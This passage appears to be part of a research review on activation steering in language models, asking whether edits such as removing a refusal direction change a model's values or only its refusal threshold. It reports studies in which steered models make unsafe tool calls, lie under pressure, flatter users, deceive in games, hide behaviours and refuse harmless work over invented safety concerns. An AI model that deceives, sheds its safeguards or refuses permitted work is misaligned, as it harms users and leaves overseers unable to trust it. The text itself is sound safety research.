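If only the refusal threshold had shifted, restoring the refusal signal should restore safe behaviour. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this with models that can call tools, for example to make a wire transfer or open a patient's record. They gave five models matched versions of harmful requests, one in chat without tools and one with tools, and used fixed rules to detect 20 forbidden actions. They then reset the hidden state's component along a refusal direction to its value in the chat version.

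| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Unsafe calls that restoring the signal prevented | Unsafe calls replaced by a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 90% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% | 6% |

A weak refusal signal predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well in every model. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of those calls, except in Gemma, and it did so mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Like a threshold, the signal seems to influence whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. However, something else must cause most of the unsafe calls.

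That could include further refusal directions, other layers, or the wording of the tool requests, which told the models to use particular tools. The chosen direction is also doubtful in Qwen and Gemma, since ablating it made them refuse harmful chat requests more often. Ablating a random direction changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points in any model.

### Whether a higher threshold is a change in values

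The main objection to the deflationary view is that it separates values too much from behavior. If values are dispositions to choose some outcomes over others, a model that used to refuse to write a scam email and now writes it has changed its values. A probe may still detect harm in the hidden states, but that doesn't help the victim. Similarly, people who would once have stolen only for £5,000 and now steal for £50 have become less honest, even if they still know that stealing is wrong.

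Defenders of the view can reply that a value should affect many kinds of choice, not just one type of response. The simplified rule makes this testable. Suppose the perceived harm of the email is 0.6, the weight on harm is 1 and the refusal threshold is 0.5. Suppose the model also has to choose between an extra gain of 0.4 for the user and sparing a stranger a harm of 0.6, with nothing to refuse. It takes the gain if the gain exceeds the weight times the perceived harm, and it calls something harmful if the perceived harm is above 0.5.

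| Edit | Refuses to write the email | Calls the email harmful | Takes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes (0.6 > 0.5) | Yes | No (0.4 < 0.6) |
| Halve the perceived harm | No (0.3 < 0.5) | No | Yes (0.4 > 0.3) |
| Halve the weight | No (0.3 < 0.5) | Yes | Yes (0.4 > 0.3) |
| Double the threshold | No (0.6 < 1.0) | Yes | No (0.4 < 0.6) |

All three edits stop the refusal, but only raising the threshold leaves the other two answers unchanged. A model with a higher threshold will behave differently from one that cares less about harm in situations that never call for a refusal. One could still argue that refusing to take part in harm is a value in its own right, and it may matter just as much to a company deploying the model.

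A developer who accepts the reply that losing refusals doesn't show a model's values got worse can't cite a high refusal rate as evidence that its values are good. Qwen3 14B made unsafe tool calls on about half of the requests it had refused in chat, so its refusals were hardly a stable disposition to begin with.

If only the threshold for refusing moves, an edited model will bluff more on questions it used to decline, but it won't mislead people more in tasks where declining isn't the issue, such as rewording someone's opinion. If the edit has changed the model's values, subtle distortions could appear in those tasks too. Meek and colleagues' hacking direction had this kind of wider effect, since it also affected lying in short stories.

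The two views differ more clearly in what they predict about preferences. If steering moves only the threshold for refusing, it should change the model's choices between pairs of outcomes no more than adding a random vector of the same length does. If steering makes the model give harm less weight, its choices should shift towards outcomes that benefit the user at other people's expense, and stronger steering should shift them further.

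## Whether honesty, moral judgement and social behaviour change too

If an edit moves only the threshold for refusing, the model should be as honest as before, make the same moral judgements and treat users the same way. Changes here would count against the deflationary view, at least when there is nothing to refuse. They wouldn't prove that the model's values had changed, because a model can also do worse on tests of these behaviours if it loses knowledge or stops answering in the required format.

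### An early study of social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure side effects of this kind. The company's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, then turned each one up and down. Accuracy on general knowledge and medical questions changed fairly little at steering factors between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply beyond that range.

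Within the range, the model's opinions changed a great deal. Moving a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration raised that share by only 3.9 points. A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias increased the model's bias score by 10% for gender and 13% for age. Two other features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of the test.

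A stable knowledge score therefore doesn't show that opinions are stable. But in preliminary tests, changing the prompt had side effects similar to steering, so the link between abortion and immigration may come from how opinions go together in the model's training text rather than from anything specific to editing hidden states. Bias scores also depend heavily on the test. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed vectors from part of BBQ, a bias test that Anthropic also used. The vectors improved results by 12.8% on BBQ but by only 1% on another test, StereoSet.

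### Five methods and nine kinds of behaviour

In SteeringSafety, Siu and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with each of five published methods.

| Method | How it finds a direction | How it edits the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference in means | Ablation at every layer |
| ACE | Difference in means | Affine ablation at one layer |
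| CAA | Difference in means, from multiple-choice prompts | Addition at one layer, only after the instruction |
| PCA | Main axis of variation among the examples | Addition at one layer |
| LAT | Main axis of variation among differences between random pairs | Addition at several layers |

The benchmark groups 18 datasets into nine perspectives: refusal, implicit bias, explicit bias, contradicting a supplied text (intrinsic hallucination), inventing facts (extrinsic hallucination), social behaviour, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgement. Social behaviour covers sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, claiming human traits, and befriending users to keep them talking. Epistemic integrity combines TruthfulQA with the sneaking test, and normative judgement combines moral dilemmas with political opinions. The main experiments remove refusal or try to reduce one kind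 of bias or hallucination, then measure everything else in the benchmark.

For each edit, the researchers chose the layer and strength that did best on the target behaviour. They first discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on everyday instructions too much. Two formulas summarize the results:

effectiveness = average over the target tests of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

entanglement = √(average over all other tests of (y′ − y)²)

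Here y is the unsteered score and y′ the steered one, both between 0 and 1. An edit that raises its target score from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half the gap to 1, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If it leaves three other tests unchanged and lowers a fourth by 0.20, its entanglement is √(0.04/4) = 0.10. Squaring gives large changes extra weight and treats improvements and harms alike, so the researchers also calculated the share of the squared total that came from harmful changes. The table shows entanglement in percentage points, with the harmful share in brackets. The row for moral judgement leaves out political opinions, where neither direction counts as harm.

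| Side effect on | Refusal removed | Hallucination targeted | Bias targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | – | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Hallucination, after refusal removal | 3.2 (72%) | – | – |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
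| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

The worst cases are much larger than these averages. One social-behaviour score fell by 76 points, and removing refusal lowered moral judgement by up to 26. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by anything from 25 points to the right to 28 points to the left, depending on the model and method. (An abstract by Siu and colleagues on the conference website gives 21 and 19.)

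The averages for refusal probably understate what a successful edit does, because the table averages over all five methods. On the prompts that the researchers used to choose settings, DIM and ACE made the models comply with 54% to 80% of harmful requests, while the other three methods never got above 7%.

Siu and colleagues warn that their analysis shows which behaviours changed together but not why. They hypothesise that models may represent more concepts than their hidden states have dimensions, so that the directions for different concepts overlap. They report no control experiment with random directions.

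### Values, competence or answer format

Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 points on average, but this is limited evidence that values and competence are separable, because the tests could miss damage to reasoning. Models had to answer in a single token, with no room to reason, and small models have little accuracy to lose on expert-level questions. The researchers also discarded settings that disrupted everyday instructions, which favours edits that leave competence intact. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination steering. Raj found that mathematics scores fell by 10 points on average in models that wrote out their solutions, which is a better guide to how steering can affect reasoning.

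The reasoning tests are still useful as a control for moral judgement. The easy science questions in ARC-C and the moral dilemmas both require a single-letter answer, so an edit that only disturbed the way a model answers should have lowered scores on both. After refusal was removed, moral judgement fell severely in Llama but hardly at all in Qwen. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar fall in the same Llama model, and edits along random directions didn't reproduce it.

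The largest fall, 26 points, may be partly due to badly formatted answers. It amounts to about 195 more wrong answers to 750 dilemmas. Llama gave 644 invalid answers to the dilemmas over 25 experiments, and the scoring counts those as wrong. If most of them came from a few edits, they could explain much of the fall. The rest looks like a loss of competence at recognizing wrongdoing rather than a change in values, since labelling a dilemma correctly doesn't show what a model would do.

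Steering Llama directly toward moral answers raised its score by up to 21.2 points, but with two of the methods the model also became more biased and invented more facts. This too suggests that those methods did not make the model care more about treating people well, since that should have made it less biased.

In the same table, steering against hallucination changed moral judgement by 6.9 points but refusal by only 0.8, which the threshold view doesn't predict. If refusal were a fragile step on top of stable values, it should have changed first. However, Siu and colleagues kept only unmistakably harmful requests, which are probably far above any threshold, whereas some of the moral dilemmas may be closely balanced. Steering might have reduced refusals more on borderline requests.

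Social behaviour is the best candidate for a change in values. A model that flatters a user is being pleasing instead of candid, and a lack of knowledge doesn't explain that. The scores are rough, because each behaviour was tested with 110 or fewer prompts and agreement between the judge model and people was only moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect), but this imprecision can't explain a fall of 76 points. Defenders of the threshold view could reply that contradicting users, or telling a lonely person that a chatbot can't be a friend, is a mild refusal. If so, the edit may have removed a general readiness to say no. That would be broader than a threshold for harmful requests, and a user would have good reason to call it a value.

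The political shifts look least like changes in values. Gemma gave an invalid answer to 35% of the political questions and Llama to 67%, so the researchers scored whichever option had the higher probability under the model, even if the model had written neither. Models usually lean left on such questions, so an edit that made their answers more random would appear as a shift to the right. Randomness wouldn't explain the shifts to the left, but the edit was meant to reduce hallucination and moved different models in opposite directions, so it is unlikely to have acted on a political value.

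Even more strangely, removing the refusal direction mostly improved epistemic integrity. This may be because an unedited model softens an objectionable opinion when a user asks for a rewording, which the sneaking test counts as distortion. Without its refusal direction, the model may just do as asked. The combined figure doesn't show whether TruthfulQA scores also improved, and an improvement would be hard to interpret anyway.

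### Why honesty is the hardest case

Honesty is the hardest case because a false answer may come from ignorance instead of dishonesty, and TruthfulQA does not separate the two. *HalluLens* (2025) describes TruthfulQA as a test of factuality on questions that people often get wrong, and notes that some of its reference answers are wrong or outdated. A steering vector that improves a model's recall could raise its TruthfulQA score without making it more honest.

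*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer. A pressure prompt gives the model a situation in which a falsehood would serve some goal, such as writing a press statement for a company. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A judge model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims.

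Take the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Statement true | Belief accurate | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No | No |

A truthfulness test scores only the third column. The honest but mistaken model in the third row would therefore score lower than the model in the fourth, which tries to mislead but tells the truth by accident.

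Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Among the ten models listed in the paper, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues also found that models with a stronger measured preference for honest outcomes over dishonest ones lied less, which supports treating the MASK score as evidence about values.

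The problem remains in newer models. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public part of MASK on 12 of them and reports honesty scores of 55 for a Gemma 4 model and 58 for Kimi K2.5. As the impostor in a game of deception, the Gemma model won 36.5% of its games and Kimi won 66.7%, so models with similar honesty scores can differ greatly in how well they deceive.

### Steering towards honesty

Ren and colleagues tried to improve honesty with representation engineering, and raised the scores of two Llama 2 models by 6.6 and 13.1 points. They trained small additions to the weights rather than intervening during inference. Asking for honesty in the system prompt worked about as well, raising the scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points.

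In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) computed a direction at each layer from pairs of honest and dishonest examples. Without changing the weights, they added these directions to the hidden states, most strongly in the middle layers and more weakly towards the first and last. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's honesty on the MASK benchmark from 20.8% to 38.0%. Steering a single layer was less reliable. It worked better than steering across layers in Mistral 7B, but it lowered honesty from 27.0% to 24.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 23.4% to 20.9% in Qwen2.5 14B. They tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and report scores for all of it, so the gains may be slightly too high. They also don't compare their directions with random ones.

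A later study found larger effects in bigger models. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and the affected user asks about it. They trained a classifier to separate hidden states from honest and evasive replies, which gave them a direction v and a boundary m. One of their methods edits only the tokens on the wrong side of the boundary:

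h′ = h + (s − h·v)v if h·v < m, and h′ = h otherwise

This method resembles activation capping with a floor, except that it moves the hidden state past the boundary to a target s in the honest range. Another method reflects the hidden state across the boundary, so states further on the wrong side move further. These methods raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5% respectively, and honesty also improved in Qwen3.6 27B.

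Such gains may not show greater honesty, because steering could also make a model more evasive or less competent. Ren and colleagues' standard score doesn't count an evasive reply as a lie, so a steered model could score higher by dodging the question or declining the task. Honesty steering would then partly be refusal steering. Herbster and colleagues have some evidence against this. They steered models that other researchers had trained to hide a particular behaviour, and an investigator discovered the behaviour 80% to 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for an earlier honesty-steering tool. Evasive replies wouldn't help an investigator. Herbster and colleagues' result from a game of deception is weaker evidence. When they steered the impostors towards honesty, the innocent players won 95% or 80% of games instead of 49%, but the impostors might also have lost because steering made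 them play badly.

The other difficulty is that an edit may change what a model believes. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along "truth" directions made most of the tested models switch their true-or-false labels in almost every case. A model steered this way might state a new falsehood sincerely. Researchers can check for this by asking the neutral questions with and without the edit. If the belief stays the same and only the statement under pressure changes, the edit has changed the model's honesty. If both change, the model may be as honest as before but wrong.

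Honesty steering also reduced competence, by an amount that depended on the method. Adding the vector to every token lowered scores on all three of Herbster and colleagues' capability tests. Moving hidden states to a target did the same in Llama, because ordinary text there falls close to the boundary between honest and dishonest states, or on the dishonest side, so the edit was applied even when there was no lie to correct. The reflecting method did the least damage. *Steering Externalities* reports that truthfulness vectors can also weaken refusal, and *AntiPaSTO* (2026) checks whether honesty steering changes arbitrary choices such as a favourite colour.

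### What newer tests add

The clearest sign that models contain the correct answer while stating a false one comes from an edit to the weights. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) instructed Llama 3.1 8B to lie in answer to 100 questions. Without any edit, the model made a clear false claim 68.4% of the time. A prompt asking for honesty lowered this to 55.7%, the best of 15 steering settings to 32.4%, and the weight edit to 8.3%. A random edit of matching size left it at 66.5%. With the weight edit, correct answers under pressure rose from 32% to 92%. The model could not have produced correct answers by evading the questions, so it must already have had most of the knowledge.

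In *The Agent Knew* (2026), steering an agent along an honesty direction reduced its false reports to 45%, compared with 67% for a random direction. Steering along the directions that best detected lies didn't reduce false reports, so a direction that detects dishonesty accurately may be no use for correcting it.

Researchers have also tried to make models' written reasoning mention what influenced their answers, such as a hint in the prompt. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found a reliable improvement only in Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models tested, and mainly on one set of questions.

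Many experiments on lying have a more basic weakness because models trained to lie for research often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, as *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) shows. Steering that makes such a model answer correctly may have corrected a mistake learned in training rather than stopped a lie. To avoid this problem, Cooney and colleagues built 13 reasoning models with verified hidden beliefs. Running the same honesty tests on these models, with and without a steering vector for better mathematics, would show whether a reasoning edit changes a model's knowledge or how honestly the model reports it.

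## Whether preferences change

Researchers testing a model's preferences can rely only on its choices, because there is no correct answer to whether it should favour writing metaphors over sorting a list. In an honesty test, by contrast, they can compare what the model states with what it believes.

### Reading preferences from choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose when they have to live with the result. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) studied the revealed preferences of 20 language models by making each model do whatever it chose. A model might choose between two questions and then answer the one it picked, or choose between 20 and 40 unit conversions and then do that many.

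For the questions, they gave each option a score u that best explains the choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The fit also allows for position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the prompt. This bias was large in several models.

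All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The average effect corresponds to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. A steering vector that strengthened this avoidance would make a model less candid without making it refuse or lie, so tests of refusal and honesty could both fail to detect the change.

Stated preferences are easier to collect, but they depend a lot on which answers a researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and compared the rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They call the dilemma choices revealed preferences, although the models faced no consequences. When the questions about values also allowed "equal" or "depends" as an answer, the rank correlation between stated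 and revealed preferences rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because the models rarely chose a side. A forced choice can make indifference look like a preference, and a slight disturbance could then reverse the choice.

### Beliefs and utilities

Suppose a model reads a patient's record and can diagnose a disease, rule it out, or defer to a doctor. It used to rule the disease out in a certain case, and after an edit to its hidden states it defers. If p is the probability of disease, the expected costs are:

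diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed case

defer: a fixed cost

Let a false alarm cost 1 and deferral 0.5. The model picks the action with the lowest expected cost.

| | p | Cost of a missed case | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 10% | 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rule out |
| Belief changes | 20% | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Defer |
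| Utility changes | 10% | 8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Defer |

In the second row, the model assigns the disease a higher probability, which is an improvement in competence if 20% is closer to the true probability. In the third, it gives more weight to avoiding a missed case, which is a change in values. The decision is the same in both rows, so the developer also needs to know what probability the model assigned to tell which change occurred.

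Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, simply asked for it. They gave four diagnosis tasks to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Each model stated a probability in one conversation and made its decision in another. The researchers then looked for the costs that best explain the decisions, assuming that a model's choices are noisy and that an action becomes less likely as its expected cost rises:

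P(action) ∝ e^−(expected cost of the action)

Only the ratios between the costs have a clear meaning, such as how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model. The costs the models gave when asked directly matched only 24% to 58%. The fitted costs may have matched better partly because the models almost always deferred in some settings, and a low enough cost of deferral predicts deferral every time.

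In a harder test, Yamin and colleagues used the fit to predict the effect of prompts that targeted only utilities or only beliefs. One kind of prompt told the models which costs to use, and the other told them the correct probability. To predict how much each would improve decisions, they changed the targeted part and kept the other fixed. They then made a second prediction using costs refitted to the models' decisions after the prompt. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual improvement.

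| Prompt | Only the targeted part changes | With refitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| States the costs | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| States the probability | −0.26 | 0.75 |

The predictions in the right-hand column use the decisions they are meant to predict, so they are less impressive than they look. In the left-hand column, the method does fairly well for prompts about costs but fails for prompts about probabilities. When the models were told the correct probability, they became more decisive, as though deferring had become less desirable, so the better information had changed their apparent utilities as well as their beliefs.

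### From prompts to hidden-state edits

Yamin and colleagues stress that their method describes only observable behaviour, not the mechanism behind it, so it is easy to apply to a steered model. A developer could ask for the same probabilities and decisions with a steering vector switched on, refit the costs, and compare their ratios with the originals. If the vector only made choices noisier, all the fitted costs should shrink by the same factor. For example, costs of 1, 4 and 0.5 might become 0.5, 2 and 0.25, but a missed case would still count four times as much as a false alarm. Comparing the ratios can therefore distinguish a change in values from added noise, provided the noise has roughly the form that the method assumes.

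The method's weak point is its reliance on the model's stated probabilities. Cheng and colleagues built a confidence vector that changed a model's stated certainty but barely changed its accuracy. Suppose a vector halved every stated probability but left the model's decisions unchanged. To explain those decisions when the disease is rare, the fit would have to roughly double the cost assigned to a missed case, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model's values had changed. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10% in the probabilities changed the main cost ratios by at most 2.5%. But a bias introduced by steering would not cancel out as random errors largely do.

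*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closest to doing this with hidden states. It steers reasoning models towards emotions such as fear, then fits a curve to how they weigh probabilities and separately measures how much larger a gain must be than a loss before they accept a gamble. One variant steers only the chain-of-thought tokens, not the final answer. However, the steering vectors represent emotions and were not designed to improve reasoning.

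### A vector that controls choices

If preferences correspond to something in the hidden states, researchers should be able to find it and change it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, scored each task as Wang and colleagues did, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from hidden states. For tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the measured scores. They call the probe's learned direction the "preference vector".

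They then showed Gemma two tasks, added the vector to the hidden states of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. With a vector only 6% as long as a typical hidden state, Gemma picked the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it picked the same task about 1% of the time. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign, and random vectors of the same length had no effect. The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing the results, but a 98-point swing is far too large to be explained by that choice.

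It is less certain that the vector represents how much the model values a task. The probe also separates true statements from false ones, and Gilg and colleagues don't rule out that steering only makes a task more salient. In Qwen3.5 122B, a probe predicted preferences even better (0.94), but steering did not shift them by a comparable amount.

The preferences also depend on the character the model is playing. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, its task scores correlated slightly negatively with its usual ones (−0.15). The probe trained on the default assistant still weakly predicted the evil persona's scores (0.24), so the two characters seem to share some of the mechanism behind their preferences, even though the preferences differ. Steering moved the choices of all six personas tested, from about 5% to 95% on average. In open-ended conversation, adding the vector made the evil persona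 more evil but did not make the default assistant measurably more evil. A developer who tests an edit only on the default assistant could miss its effects when a user has the model play another role.

In this experiment, Gilg and colleagues pushed the two options in opposite directions, whereas ordinary steering, such as adding a mathematics vector, usually shifts every token in the same direction. Suppose that task A reaches 2 along the preference direction and task B reaches 1. Adding 3 to both gives 5 and 4, which leaves the gap at 1. Capping the original values at 1.5 would cut the gap to 0.5, and directional ablation would remove it. If later layers only compare the two values, adding a vector could leave every pairwise choice unchanged and still change whether the model agrees to do a task at all.

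Some of the open-ended results fit this. Gemma refused harmless requests over invented safety concerns when its hidden states were pushed one way along the vector. Pushing them the other way made it comply more with harmful requests and sometimes turn down work as beneath it.

### Altruism in the Dictator Game

*Persona Vectors in Games* tests a model's preferences by having it divide hypothetical money. The researchers built a difference-in-means vector from Qwen2.5 7B's altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas, and added it to the model's hidden states during play. In the Dictator Game, the model gave away $15 of $100 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. The other player can't respond in this game, so fear of retaliation can't explain the larger gift. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, so a generous offer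 may only reflect a belief that a low one would be rejected.

Steering away from altruism reduced gifts slightly at first, but at higher strengths they rose again. If strong steering in either direction raises gifts, some of the increase may come from disrupting the model, which perhaps then defaults to a conventional even split. Steering with a random vector of the same length could settle this, but the main experiments don't include that test. The direction does clearly affect the model's justifications. The word "kind" appeared about once per answer with strong altruism steering and almost never without it, while steering the other way made "utility" come up more often.

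Steering sometimes also affected the model's words and its choices differently. In the Apology Game, where the model decides how much to pay someone it has harmed, the strongest steering tripled the altruism ratings from a judge model but raised the payment by only 50%. In a game about trusting a partner who had previously betrayed the model, a forgiveness vector made the answers sound more forgiving but reduced the amounts. In its steered answers, the model talked about rebuilding confidence with small, careful sums of around $30. If the researchers had relied on the judge's ratings alone, they would have reported that the vector made the model's choices in this game more forgiving.

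They also built separate vectors for the model's expectations of how altruistic or forgiving other people are. These changed its predictions about others more than the vectors for its own conduct did. The two kinds of vector overlap, but the result suggests that a developer could partly separate a model's preferences from its expectations of others within the hidden states, not only in a fitted formula.

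### Choices after the steering stops

All these edits were active while the model chose. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether an edit can affect a choice made after it is switched off. They built a vector from the difference between passages about good states, such as contentment, and bad ones, such as dread. A model then wrote for six turns about each of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They steered the model with the vector only during one zone's turns. The model then chose, without steering, which zone to continue in.

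Positive steering made the model write more cheerfully about the zone, so its later choice might only reflect its own words. To exclude this, Berg and Kaiser had the model write everything without steering and then process the finished text again, with the vector active on one zone's turns. The words were identical in every condition. What differed was the key–value cache, the stored results of earlier computation that later tokens draw on through attention. The outcome is the change this causes in

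log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

In five of seven models, positive steering raised this difference, negative steering lowered it, and stronger steering usually had a larger effect. Random vectors had much smaller effects, and vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow also had smaller effects. The other two models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, showed no robust effect.

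The model apparently stored one zone as a pleasant place, which explains the effect better than a change in its preferences does. This is closer to a new belief about an option than to a new way of weighing options. The effect was just as large when the steered passages described a visit by someone called Maya instead of the model's own visit. The model also predicted that Sam, who had never been to either zone, would favour the same one.

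If developers steer only the chain of thought and let the model answer unedited, the answer still draws on a cache that the edit has changed. To get the original model back, they would have to process the text again without the vector. Nobody seems to have tested whether a reasoning vector leaves traces that affect choices, though the weaker results for neutral concepts suggest that any such traces might be smaller. A check on a base model could miss them altogether. In the one model family that Berg and Kaiser followed through training, the effect was small at first and emerged mainly during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

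OLMo 2 32B also acted on the steering itself. When given a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment", it used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with about 7% under random vectors. Berg and Kaiser don't claim that the model felt anything. They also cite an Anthropic finding that representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence its preferences, so such effects aren't confined to small open models.

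### Favourite colours as a control

Steering aimed at one value shouldn't change a model's unrelated preferences. Michael Clark used this as a control in *AntiPaSTO*. He steered models towards and away from honesty on 1,360 everyday dilemmas and added 40 questions that honesty shouldn't affect, some about arbitrary preferences, such as blue or red, and some about mathematics. His method rotates and rescales parts of the weight matrices, so it isn't strictly a hidden-state edit, but he also tested plain activation addition. The table shows the share of answers that switched between yes and no.

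| Model | Method | Honesty questions | Control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | AntiPaSTO | 29.9% | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Activation addition | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | AntiPaSTO | 13.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | Activation addition | 12.0% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AntiPaSTO | 12.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activation addition | 3.5% | 22.8% |

Wherever steering had an effect, the control answers switched about as often as the honesty answers, or more often. Prompting can also switch control answers, as when telling Qwen3 4B to be honest or dishonest switched 73.3% of them. The combined control figure mixes preferences with competence, because a mathematics answer that switches usually changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Clark reports the categories separately for one reasoning model, OLMo 3 7B. Between the two ends of the steering range, its log-odds moved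 by 0.8 on honesty, 1.0 on mathematics and 1.6 on arbitrary preferences.

A change in a model's favourite colour is harmless, and easy to cause if the preference is weak. Colour choices are still a useful control because they show how much of a change in choices is specific to the value being steered. If steering for honesty shifts colour choices twice as much as choices in honesty dilemmas, the shift in the dilemmas is poor evidence that the model has become more honest.

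### Reasoning edits and preferences

These experiments show that editing hidden states can change a model's choices when the edit is designed to do so. Two searches of preprints found no study that applies an edit meant to improve reasoning and then measures preferences. The shifts in political answers in SteeringSafety came from steering meant to reduce hallucination, not to improve reasoning.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3 4B towards long-term thinking, which multiplied the odds of a long-term over a short-term completion by about 3.4. In the same layers, they found a direction for how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far, at right angles to the one for time preference. Steering towards more reliable reasoning might therefore leave the model's time preference unchanged.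 But they did not steer along the reliability direction, and both quantities follow the same curved surface in hidden-state space, so a large push in a straight line could still change both.

Extra written reasoning does seem to change the same preference, though not in a consistent direction. It made the 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter one more patient. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) examines moral choices by switching reasoning on and off while keeping the weights fixed. None of this shows what a steering vector would do, because switching reasoning on or off changes how much the model writes before it chooses.

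The missing experiment would be easier to interpret if it used choices in which skill makes no difference, such as how to divide $100 with a stranger. A model given a vector that improves its mathematics might choose mathematics tasks more often because it now expects to do them well. In the design that Wang and colleagues used, this would look like a new preference for mathematics, although the model had only changed its belief, perhaps correctly, about how well it would do.

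### Whether there is a stable preference to move

If a model's preference changes whenever the question is reworded, it can't meaningfully be said to drift. The evidence for stable preferences varies considerably between models. Wang and colleagues measured coherence by how often a model's choices formed a cycle, in which it chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in many steering experiments, was the least capable of the 20 models on their index. Much of the research on side effects may therefore use models whose preferences are too weak to show a clear change, or so weak that almost any edit appears to change them.

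The same model can also be stable in one test and erratic in another. Without a deadline, Qwen3 4B kept its preference between early and late rewards when Rios-Sialer and colleagues swapped the order of the options. They then told it that the money had to arrive within one to five years, and offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. About half the time, it chose the larger sum, which would arrive too late, and its choice depended largely on which option came first. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes checking for this by giving two labels to the same alternative and seeing whether the model picks each half the time.

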